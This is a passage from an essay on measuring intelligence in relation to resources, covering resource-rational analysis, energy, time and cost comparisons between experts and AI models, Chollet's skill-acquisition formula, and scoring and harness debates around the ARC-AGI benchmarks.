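Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, show that in their framework, choosing the right price for resources gives the same solution as setting a budget or minimizing the resources used to reach a fixed result. Their example of a budget is an author who improves an article until the deadline, and their example of a fixed result is a student who does just enough work to pass a class.

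The equivalence can fail when we must choose from a short list of agents. If B were worth 62 instead of 80, it would still be the best choice under a budget of 10, but it would not be the best at any price. A beats it at any price above 0.22, and C beats it at any price below 0.37. The equivalence returns if we can mix agents and the budget applies to the average cost. Using A for ten jobs out of eleven and C for the other costs 10 per job on average and yields about 63, so B is no longer the best choice under the budget either.

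Penalizing computation also leads to a regress. An agent that tries to find the best balance between the value of a result and the computation it takes has to solve a harder problem than the original one, and solving that problem takes computation too. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent searches until something interrupts it, without reasoning about its own limits. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) adds that to an outside observer, the agent will seem to have been weighing utility against computation. Russell and Subramanian instead leave the optimization to the program's designer.

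### Explaining human mistakes

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths explain human behaviour by putting a price on time and effort. In their method, *resource-rational analysis*, researchers start with a problem that people face and a set of mental procedures people might use. They then find the procedure with the best results after subtracting the cost of the time and effort it takes, and compare the resulting predictions with what people do.

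One application is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just seen. Suppose someone starts 64 units away from the right answer, each adjustment halves the error, and the effort of each adjustment is as bad as 3 units of error. The first four adjustments are worthwhile because they reduce the error by 32, 16, 8 and 4. The fifth would reduce it by only 2, so the person should stop with an error of 4. If errors mattered four times as much, two more adjustments would be worthwhile and the remaining error would be 1. An observer who ignored the effort of thinking would call both final errors irrational.

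Researchers could choose the costs and procedures so that almost any mistake looks optimal. A resource-rational explanation is therefore more convincing when the costs have been measured separately, or when it predicts something new, such as how much a bias will shrink when accuracy matters more.

### Scarcity as part of the definition

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, an intelligent system has finite computing power, must respond in time to new tasks that can arrive at any moment, and can't count on already knowing what it needs.

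By Wang's definition, the lookup table for noughts and crosses isn't intelligent, despite its excellent ratio, because it already has all the knowledge it needs and never adapts. AIXI isn't intelligent either, because it has unlimited computation.

Legg and Hutter object to resource limits because extra computing power shouldn't disqualify a system, and that objection applies here too. A defender of Wang can answer that resources are insufficient relative to the tasks a system might face, and an open world can always provide harder tasks. This answer works for any finite computer, but it still excludes AIXI, even though AIXI would outperform every system that qualifies.

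A second objection is that people who have mastered noughts and crosses also know everything they need, yet they haven't become less intelligent. Wang can reply that their intelligence lies in how they learned the game and what they could learn next, and that their skill is only a product of that ability. This makes Wang's definition hard to apply to a finished performance, because a perfect game could come from a person or from the table. The definition also doesn't supply a score. A rat and a physicist both adapt with too little knowledge and time, and comparing them still requires a measure of how well each does.

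## Which resource to count

However a measure accounts for resources, someone has to decide which ones to count. Goertzel's formula combines memory, time and energy into a single number, but the same systems could rank differently on each. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured the time, money and energy that five AI models used on 220 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations. Experts had done each task without AI and recorded how long it took.

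### A person and a model on the same tasks

Five of the tasks were for software developers. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tried each one once, and another AI model judged its work at least as good as the expert's on four of them. The table shows the total resources GLM 5.2 used on all five attempts, divided by its four successes. The expert's figures are averages for the same four tasks, with time priced at the median wage for software developers.

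| Resource per successful task | Expert | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.67 hours | 0.53 hours |
| Money | $235 | $1.95 |
| Energy | 0.26 megajoules | 0.44 megajoules |

GLM 5.2 is about seven times as fast as the expert and costs about 1/120 as much, but the expert uses about 40% less energy. Zeinali and colleagues did not measure the experts' energy use, so the estimate here multiplies 3.67 hours by the brain's power use, which *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) reports as about 20 watts.

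The energy result depends on what is counted. Adding a 30-watt laptop would raise the expert's total to 0.66 megajoules, and GLM 5.2 would then win on energy as well. *More than MACs* (2025) argues for counting everything the brain does, including seeing and keeping the body stable, because people can't switch those processes off. The same argument applies to the rest of the body. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, or 1.28 megajoules in 3.67 hours. But GLM 5.2's figure also leaves things out, since it covers its processors and memory but not cooling or training.

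The results for time and money are more secure. If a developer on the same wage spent an hour checking each of GLM 5.2's attempts, each success would take about 1.8 hours and cost $82, still well below the expert's figures. But five tasks are very few, and the AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked. Across all the occupations, GLM 5.2 also matched or beat the work of experts who used AI themselves only about half as often as that of unaided experts.

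The ranking of models can also depend on which resource is counted. GLM 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B both cost about $2 and took about 22 minutes per task, on a weighted average across occupations. GLM 5.2 produced $191 of net value per hour, compared with $102 for GPT-OSS 120B, and it also produced more per dollar. But GPT-OSS 120B used 68% less energy, so it produced $276 per megajoule, compared with $168 for GLM 5.2. A chip costs the same to rent whether it is computing or waiting for data, but its energy use varies with its workload.

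### Costs missing from research papers

AI researchers have often reported how well a system performs without saying much about the resources it used. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, listed eight kinds of resource: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human work, computation, networks and time. They then looked for these in the papers on five versions of DeepMind's Go program and on 20 systems that played Atari games. By their count, none of the papers accounted for hardware, and few accounted fully for software.

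The Go programs could be compared on playing strength, computation and help from people, which was estimated from the ratings of the players each program had learned from. AlphaGo Zero played better than the earliest version, used less computation and learned from no human games. AlphaZero did not improve on the best earlier combinations of the three, but it could also play chess and shogi, which the comparison did not measure.

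Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also pointed out that a system can seem to use few resources because other people supply some of them. A company that replaces its call centre with an automated phone menu saves wages, but its customers spend longer on the phone. Whichever resource a measure counts, it can leave out the amount that other people supply.

### Time and computation

Time is easy to measure, and counting it rewards systems that answer quickly. The simplest way to improve a time score is to add hardware. Zeinali and colleagues ran the same model on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and then on eight. On eight, it finished 22% sooner and produced work of almost the same value, but used 3.24 times as much energy.

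Counting computation avoids rewarding a system just for using more chips. Researchers can count the operations a program performs or the hours it spends on a particular chip. Both counts favour better algorithms, but comparing hours on different chips requires a conversion rate. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, for example, treated one of Google's second-generation AI chips as equal to 36 graphics chips or 180 ordinary processors. Hours also don't show how many operations were performed, because chips rarely run at full speed. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that clusters of AI chips achieve only 45% to 55% of their theoretical speed.

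*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts only the computation that researchers use for experiments. Its eight tasks are open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The researcher, either a person or an AI model, describes each experiment in words. An AI coder, the same one for every researcher, then runs it on a single H100 and reports the result. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

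Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours of chip time and a model reaches that score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The one with the lower final score is counted as needing its full budget to reach that score, even if it stopped improving much earlier, which can exaggerate the gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

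Models can raise their multiplier by thinking more, because the measure doesn't count the computation they use to plan experiments. The older Opus 5.0 did better at higher reasoning-effort settings. Jaffe and Sherburn also made a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (chunks of text) or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier was 1.38 times that of Opus 5.0 at its maximum setting, though the confidence interval included no improvement, and each run cost 53% more. Spending more on thinking makes sense for a laboratory that is short of chips for experiments, but the multiplier would be a misleading measure of how efficiently a model uses computation overall.

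The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, regardless of the computation used, with no clear acceleration. So recent models reach good results much faster, but their final results haven't improved as sharply.

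All of these tasks come with a quick and reliable way to score each attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' multipliers roughly halved. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison still had access to the scores.

### Energy

A joule is the same in every country and every year, so energy seems like a good basis for comparing brains with machines. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) proposed a measure based on how much power a system needs for a given level of intelligence. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) inverted the ratio and applied it to AI models that can run on personal computers. They divided the share of questions a model answered correctly by the average power its chip drew.

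On this measure, the best combination of model and chip improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Its success rate rose from 23% to 71%, and the results imply that its average power fell from about 290 watts to 170.

A watt is a rate of energy use, so this ratio ignores how long each answer takes. A chip that drew half the power but took four times as long would double its score while using twice as much energy per answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy per joule, which improved 18-fold. Better models contributed a factor of about three to both figures. Better hardware contributed a factor of 1.7 to accuracy per watt but 5.9 to accuracy per joule, because newer chips are faster and also draw less power.

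The way people run a model also affects its score. A data-centre chip that handled 64 questions at once achieved 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as one that handled them one at a time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured only the AI chip's power, so moving part of the work to the computer's ordinary processor would look like an energy saving.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that the other half of the ratio needs more attention. A system can spend energy storing information that doesn't help it, and Djordjevic wants to credit only the information that does:

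*learning efficiency = useful information gained ÷ energy dissipated while learning*

Useful information is the information in a system's internal state that helps predict or control things that matter for its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations provide. Someone has to specify those goals, as with the rewards in Legg and Hutter's environments.

Djordjevic illustrates the formula with a game that shows a player two random bits in each of eight rounds. One bit determines the right action and the other is irrelevant. One learner stores only the relevant bit, a second memorizes a table covering both bits, and a third stores only the irrelevant bit. The first two make no mistakes in training and gain one useful bit each, while the third gains none. Djordjevic measures energy in units of the least heat that physics allows for erasing one bit. The first learner uses 16 units and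 the second uses 24, so the first is 50% more efficient. The first learner also succeeds in every new environment with different amounts of irrelevant detail, while the second succeeds in 54%.

The rule's 50% advantage comes from assuming that the table requires three erasures per round and the rule only two. Real computers also use far more energy than the physical minimum. Djordjevic acknowledges that nobody yet has a general way to measure useful information. A chess program that has finished learning gets an efficiency of zero, however well it plays, so Djordjevic reports a system's capability separately.

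### Money

Money can measure chips, electricity, data and wages in one unit, which is useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a system. But prices can change while the system stays the same. Zeinali and colleagues calculated that GLM 5.2's software attempts would have cost $1.25 each at one cloud company's published rates and $2.09 at another's. A company can also make its model look more efficient by selling access at a loss. According to *Photons = Tokens*, some of the fall in the price of AI output comes from changes that don't save energy.

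Costs can also drop sharply after minor engineering work. In early tests, Jaffe and Sherburn changed their software to reuse more of the text a model had already processed. This cut the cost of running the model about fivefold without changing its results. In the main experiment, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay. The model's advantage in cost per run is therefore about 32-fold, far larger than its advantage in experimental computation.

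Accounting mistakes can greatly change an estimate of efficiency. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) describes a student team that built a system with 35.2 hours of work and $69 of AI tools. The team first calculated that AI had made the project 19.4 times as efficient, then cut this to 9.9 after correcting two mistakes. It had calculated the cost of a flat-rate subscription from the amount of text processed, and had used pay rates from the wrong labour market. The lower figure still depends on the students' guess that professionals would have needed 329 hours without AI.

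### Data and design work

Researchers measure data by counting examples, words or rounds of experience. Counting data favors systems that learn quickly, as in the AIQ test, which gives every agent the same number of rounds. A system can get a better score by learning before the count starts, or by having designers build in what it would otherwise have to learn. François Chollet's measure, the subject of the next section, is meant to count both. A system can also replace data with computation. AlphaGo Zero used no records of human games, but it played a vast number of games against itself.

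Designers' work is harder to count. It is usually measured in hours or wages, which favors methods that need little adjustment by hand. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) concludes that growth in computing power has been the main cause of AI progress, but also counts human intellectual work as an input. Developers can understate this input by reporting only the version that worked and omitting the work of finding it. Most systems also depend on free software that other people wrote, and few developers could say how many hours that took.

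### Larger brains and larger bank accounts

Yudkowsky's formula divides by resources but doesn't specify which ones. This caused a problem in a draft by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about how AI might overtake people. They defined intelligence by the formula, then wrote that extra hardware could make AI vastly more intelligent. LessWrong readers objected that, by this definition, extra hardware would increase an AI's optimization power but not its intelligence.

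One reader suggested separating *internal resources*, such as a larger brain, from *external resources*, such as a larger bank account. In Legg and Hutter's framework, internal resources affect only how an agent chooses its actions, while external ones affect which actions are available. The reader therefore proposed defining intelligence as an agent's optimization power with its available actions held constant. Someone who solves a puzzle by bribing the examiner does better than someone who can't afford a bribe, but isn't more intelligent. Observations must also be held constant, or a sighted person would count as more intelligent than an equally clever blind one.

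This proposal gives the village idiot no credit for finding the password to a fortune. It also keeps a mouse from scoring below an ant for having a larger brain, since the measure now credits the larger brain. The reader admitted that the wording wasn't exact. A poor person can take the same action as a rich one by asking a bank to transfer a million dollars, but the bank will refuse.

Another reader asked which side of the line hands fall on. A person who lost their hands would find it harder to solve even problems unrelated to hands, because they could no longer take notes or type a program. A computer's power supply raises the same question, since the machine can't think without it.

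To make a fair comparison, this reader imagined putting an AI in a human body, with a silicon brain that runs on blood sugar, human eyes and ears, and no network connection. But if the AI couldn't keep the body breathing, it would die before it could solve many problems. The result also wouldn't help predict what AI will do, because real computers have fast network connections and can draw more power as needed.

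Rented computers are even harder to classify. Suppose an AI pays a cloud company to search for the answer to a problem. If the AI sends the problem as an action and receives the answer as an observation, the rented computer is part of the environment and counts as an external resource. If the owner instead uses the same money to run the AI itself on that computer, the computer is part of the agent and counts as internal, even though the calculation could be identical. Examiners can still compare agents fairly by listing what belongs to each one and giving them all the same tools and money, but the result will depend on what they count as part of each agent.

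### Training, copies and evolution

The comparison between GLM 5.2 and the software experts left out how each acquired their skills. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that training a leading model takes tens of gigawatt-hours. Suppose GLM 5.2 took 10 gigawatt-hours, or 36 million megajoules. Spread over a million successful tasks, that adds 36 megajoules to each, about 80 times the energy GLM 5.2 used to do the work, but it adds only 0.036 megajoules if spread over a billion.

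Martínez-Plumed and colleagues separate the cost of creating a system from the cost of applying it:

*average cost per use = cost of creating the system ÷ number of uses + average cost of applying it*

If the formula divides the resources used to develop a model by its number of uses, the more popular of two identical models looks more efficient. Developers can also make a new model look more efficient by assuming that it will have a great many users. But the formula gives them a good reason to make systems general, since a model that works for many purposes spreads those resources over more uses.

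Training the expert took energy too. A brain that uses 20 watts consumes about 15,800 megajoules in 25 years. A career of 80,000 hours fits about 21,800 tasks of 3.67 hours, so the expert's upbringing adds 0.72 megajoules to each task, for a total of 0.99 megajoules. On these assumptions, GLM 5.2 would use less energy per task than the expert after about 66 million successful tasks. All copies of a model share the same training, but every new expert needs another upbringing. However, people do much more in their first 25 years than prepare for work, so it may be unfair to count all of that energy as job training.

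Going back further would mean counting the resources evolution used to produce the human brain. It would be unfair to count these only against the expert, because GLM 5.2 also depends on what evolution produced. It learned from human writing and runs on chips that people designed. Djordjevic's formula avoids the issue by counting only the energy dissipated while a system learns or adapts, so if an animal is born knowing how to find food, the formula counts no energy for that knowledge.

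An employer choosing between the expert and GLM 5.2 for next week's work can reasonably ignore both training and evolution, because the choice doesn't change the resources already spent on them. But Yudkowsky compares how well engineers and natural selection design things, so evolution's time and trials count.

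## Efficiency in learning new skills: Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how well it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this definition, it matters how the expert and GLM 5.2 acquired their skills, though an employer can ignore it.

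Skill alone isn't enough to measure intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in the answers, as engineers have done in programs for IQ puzzles, or by supplying huge amounts of data. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations from practice, with a good response to each. In a new situation, it gives the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice this table could master any video game, but it wouldn't improve at anything unlike its data. He saw the same weakness in OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

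### The formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the *skill program* it produces. When developers train a network to play a game, the training algorithm is part of the learning system and the finished network is the skill program. Only the learning system can be intelligent. The formula scores it on each task and averages the results:

*intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]*

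The ratio is an expected value because training can turn out differently each time. A training run that doesn't reach the required skill adds nothing to it.

The tasks make up the *scope*, and whoever does the measuring decides how much each one is worth. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to cover every computable environment because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. He therefore restricts the scope to tasks that matter to people.

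The rest of the formula depends on the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of this program that the system has before training. If the program is 1,000 bits long and the system's initial state supplies 200 of them, the priors are 0.2. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing about birds barely lowers a chess learner's score.

*Experience* is the new, relevant information that the system receives in training, again measured as a share of the solution. Suppose each pass through the training material offers everything the learner still lacks. A learner that absorbs all 800 missing bits on the first pass has an experience of 0.8. A learner that absorbs half of what is new on each pass receives 800 bits, then 400, then 200 and so on, so its experience approaches 1.6.

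*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. (Chollet's text describes it as the share these two explain, but the equation measures the share they leave unexplained, and the argument depends on the equation's version.) If 400 bits are missing, the difficulty is 0.4. The fast learner's ratio is then 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4, and the slow learner's is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 1.6), or about 0.22.

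A program can be perfect in training and still lack much of the information it needs for new cases. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. The point at −0.75 has the label "false" and the point at 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it gets the next point wrong, because the point at −0.1 is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that the simplest summary of the past would discard.

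A system scores zero under this formula if its practice covers every situation in the test. The shortest program that is perfect in practice is then also good enough for the test, so the generalization difficulty is zero. The same is true if engineers build the solution into the system.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet offered it as a guide for designing tests and said that other definitions could also be valid.

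He also listed resources that the formula leaves out, including computation, time, energy and risk. He thought that the efficient use of information was the most useful target for research at the time, and that it often stands in for energy and risk. An animal that learns from fewer attempts usually uses less energy and takes fewer risks. Efficient use of information doesn't stand in for computation, since a system that thinks for a year about three examples gets the same score as a child who thinks for a minute.

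### Puzzles on a grid

Along with the formula, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. One rule, for example, completes a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The tasks require only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with. Every task is different, and developers never see the private ones. The test is designed to hold priors and experience constant rather than measure them.

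For years, larger language models barely raised ARC scores. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), wrote that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% within a computing limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Each doubling of computation added about 1.6 points on average.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the next competition, with Yi-Chia Chen's system in first place at 91.25%.

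Some of this progress may come from practice rather than greater intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, argues this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model can generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on its own reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had received the puzzles as plain digits, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them. The model must have been trained on a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show how much the material helped. In the formula, such practice raises a system's priors and lowers the difficulty of the task, so its test score could rise without any increase in its intelligence.

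In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model only on ARC's own puzzles, with no pretraining. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, it solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks. Vakde argues that even ARC-AGI-1 is still unsolved if the goal is to learn from little data, because that goal rules out language models and systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

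### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. AI models learn little more from their prompt than that they are playing a game and should try to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

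The designers used program length to check that the games were different enough. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, they judged the games too similar. There are 25 easier public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

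### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game, including those spent finding out how it works. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished by their number of actions and takes someone near the middle as the baseline, such as the third of five. The AI's score is:

*level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.1², or 1%, instead of the 10% it would be without squaring. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio so that an AI can't get a respectable score while wasting many actions.

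In an official run, the AI in this example would never reach 100 actions, because the foundation stops a model after five times the human median. Finishing at that limit would earn only about 4%, so being stopped loses the model few points on that level. But it also prevents the model from playing later levels, which carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the last one makes up 5/15 of the score and the first only 1/15. A player that completes only the first four can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it uses.

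*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different limits on the score for a single level. The text puts the maximum at 115%, but the equation caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. No game can score above 100% overall, so the difference matters only when very efficient levels make up for inefficient ones. For example, if an AI reaches the cap on the first four of five levels, it could take 1.2 times as many actions as the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game under the text's rule, or nearly 1.7 times as many under the equation.

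Critics have also disputed the baseline. When the test launched, a Hacker News commenter, in a thread started by the user lairv, relayed the complaint that it used the second-best human player rather than an average one. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* uses the median player among those who finished, which still excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. A score of 100% is therefore well above ordinary human performance.

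### From under 1% to 100%

No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models. By December, the best score was 100%.

The results depend on the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A *provider adapter* uses the model company's own system to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to summarize long conversations. These are scores on the semi-private games:

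| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each unfamiliar game, wrote them down as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. The winners of the 2025 preview competition had mostly searched for a combination of moves that happened to work.

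The December scores come from Faisal, who also reports that Tufa Labs scored 72.56%, the best result in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition. Nobody has yet won that competition's grand prize.

### Thinking is free

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves, or run calculations with its own tools, without lowering its score. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, and uses the number of actions as a proxy for all of them. This works well for data and risk, since every action brings new information and may lose the game, but less well for computation.

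*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a player can do between moves. The harness has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. A model could try a million plans in such a simulation, and the test would count only the moves it finally makes in the game. Scientists work in a similar way when experiments are expensive, so it is reasonable to count this as intelligence. But doing so brings the test close to universal intelligence, which doesn't count computation either.

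Astra beats most people when we count actions, but it costs far more per game. Its runs at medium effort or above cost between about $17,000 and $48,000. If a run covers each of the 55 semi-private games once, the cheapest costs about $315 a game. That is about 16 times the cost of human testers, who received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, or roughly $20 a game.

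Astra usually cost less to run at higher effort settings. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, because better reasoning led to fewer moves and so to fewer calls to the model. This gives some support to the foundation's choice, but it only compares one model with itself. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows cost and score on separate axes, so readers can decide how much a few extra points are worth. The competitions instead set a budget, such as the $50 of computing that entrants had for 120 tasks on ARC-AGI-2.

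Counting actions is also a problem, because neither the models nor the human testers had much reason to save them. OpenAI points out that models don't know how the foundation will score them, and the human testers earned their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they took. A player who explores an odd corner of the game out of curiosity loses points, even if that player could have finished sooner.

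### Which harness is fair?

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old messages. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

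The foundation uses a plain harness because it wants to know how a model copes with a problem that nobody prepared it for, just as its human testers start with no knowledge of the games. A harness can contain much of its designers' intelligence. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation even released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

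The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's answer. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers. He admitted that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less even, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. The article's own comparison is uneven in another way, because it compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the easier public games with Opus 5's official 30.2%.

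Chollet's formula supports his distinction. Advice on how to play ARC games is prior knowledge about the task, so it belongs in the denominator. A general ability to remember one's own reasoning is part of the learning system, which the formula is meant to measure. People keep their memories from one move to the next and would also do badly if they forgot each plan after carrying out its first step, so OpenAI had the better argument on this point.

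The distinction is harder to apply to methods such as writing the rules as a program. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% with an agent system it describes as general-purpose. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system, Tycho, that scored 100% on the public games for $2,986. ARC Prize doesn't treat community results as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, though it expects the best ideas to end up inside the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, began as a way of prompting models before OpenAI trained o1 to do it.

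Scores from custom harnesses can also leave out some of the actions taken. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. That score leaves out the actions from the lower-scoring attempt, although the test is supposed to measure a first encounter with the game.

Even between general-purpose harnesses, the choice can change which model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness, but Astra with the adapter scores higher than either model does on the standard harness. The standard figures are better for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapter figures are closer to what customers get.

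### Is fast learning the same as intelligence?

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to it. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring skills is a process. Chollet can agree with much of this, since he never claimed that his definition was the only correct one.

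The formula departs from ordinary usage by giving little credit for skill that comes from prior knowledge. A consultant who has seen thousands of patients might diagnose a difficult case at once, but the relevant knowledge counts as priors and leaves little to generalize. A student who learns unusually fast may score higher even after missing several diagnoses, though a patient would still choose the consultant. As a system masters more of the tasks in its scope, its measured intelligence on them falls, much as Yudkowsky's ratio can fall when an AI gains more hardware.

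Chollet's formula also assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each new task with a blank memory, apart from its built-in priors. People, however, carry skills from one job to the next for decades, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* suggests extending the formula to cover this. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a game that most people finish or abandon in under ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra can do very well at that and still lack the ability to keep what it learned after a session ends, which Forrester found missing.

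The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Models now meet that standard on these games when efficiency is counted in actions, but the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. It has always described the gap between people and machines as a moving target. A critic could object that if every test is replaced by a harder one once machines pass it, no result could show that machines had met the definition. The foundation's best defence is that its definition requires "any skill", and 135 short games cover very few of the skills people can learn.

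## What a system can do and what it does

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The higher score is the better estimate of its intelligence if intelligence is a *latent capacity*, meaning what a system could achieve under suitable conditions. If intelligence is instead *exerted optimization*, meaning the effect a system actually has on outcomes, both scores are right, because the model achieved more with the second harness.

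Yudkowsky's count in bits measures the optimization a system exerts, since it starts from the outcome that came about. In 2008 a reader objected that intelligence is inside the mind and that behaviour is only good evidence of it. The reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody was there to move its pieces, and whether an AI in a box would be unintelligent until it escaped. Yudkowsky replied by asking how anyone could tell a Deep Blue with no means of acting from a heavy metal box. Another reader gave the example of a tree that would play excellent chess if it had some way to communicate.

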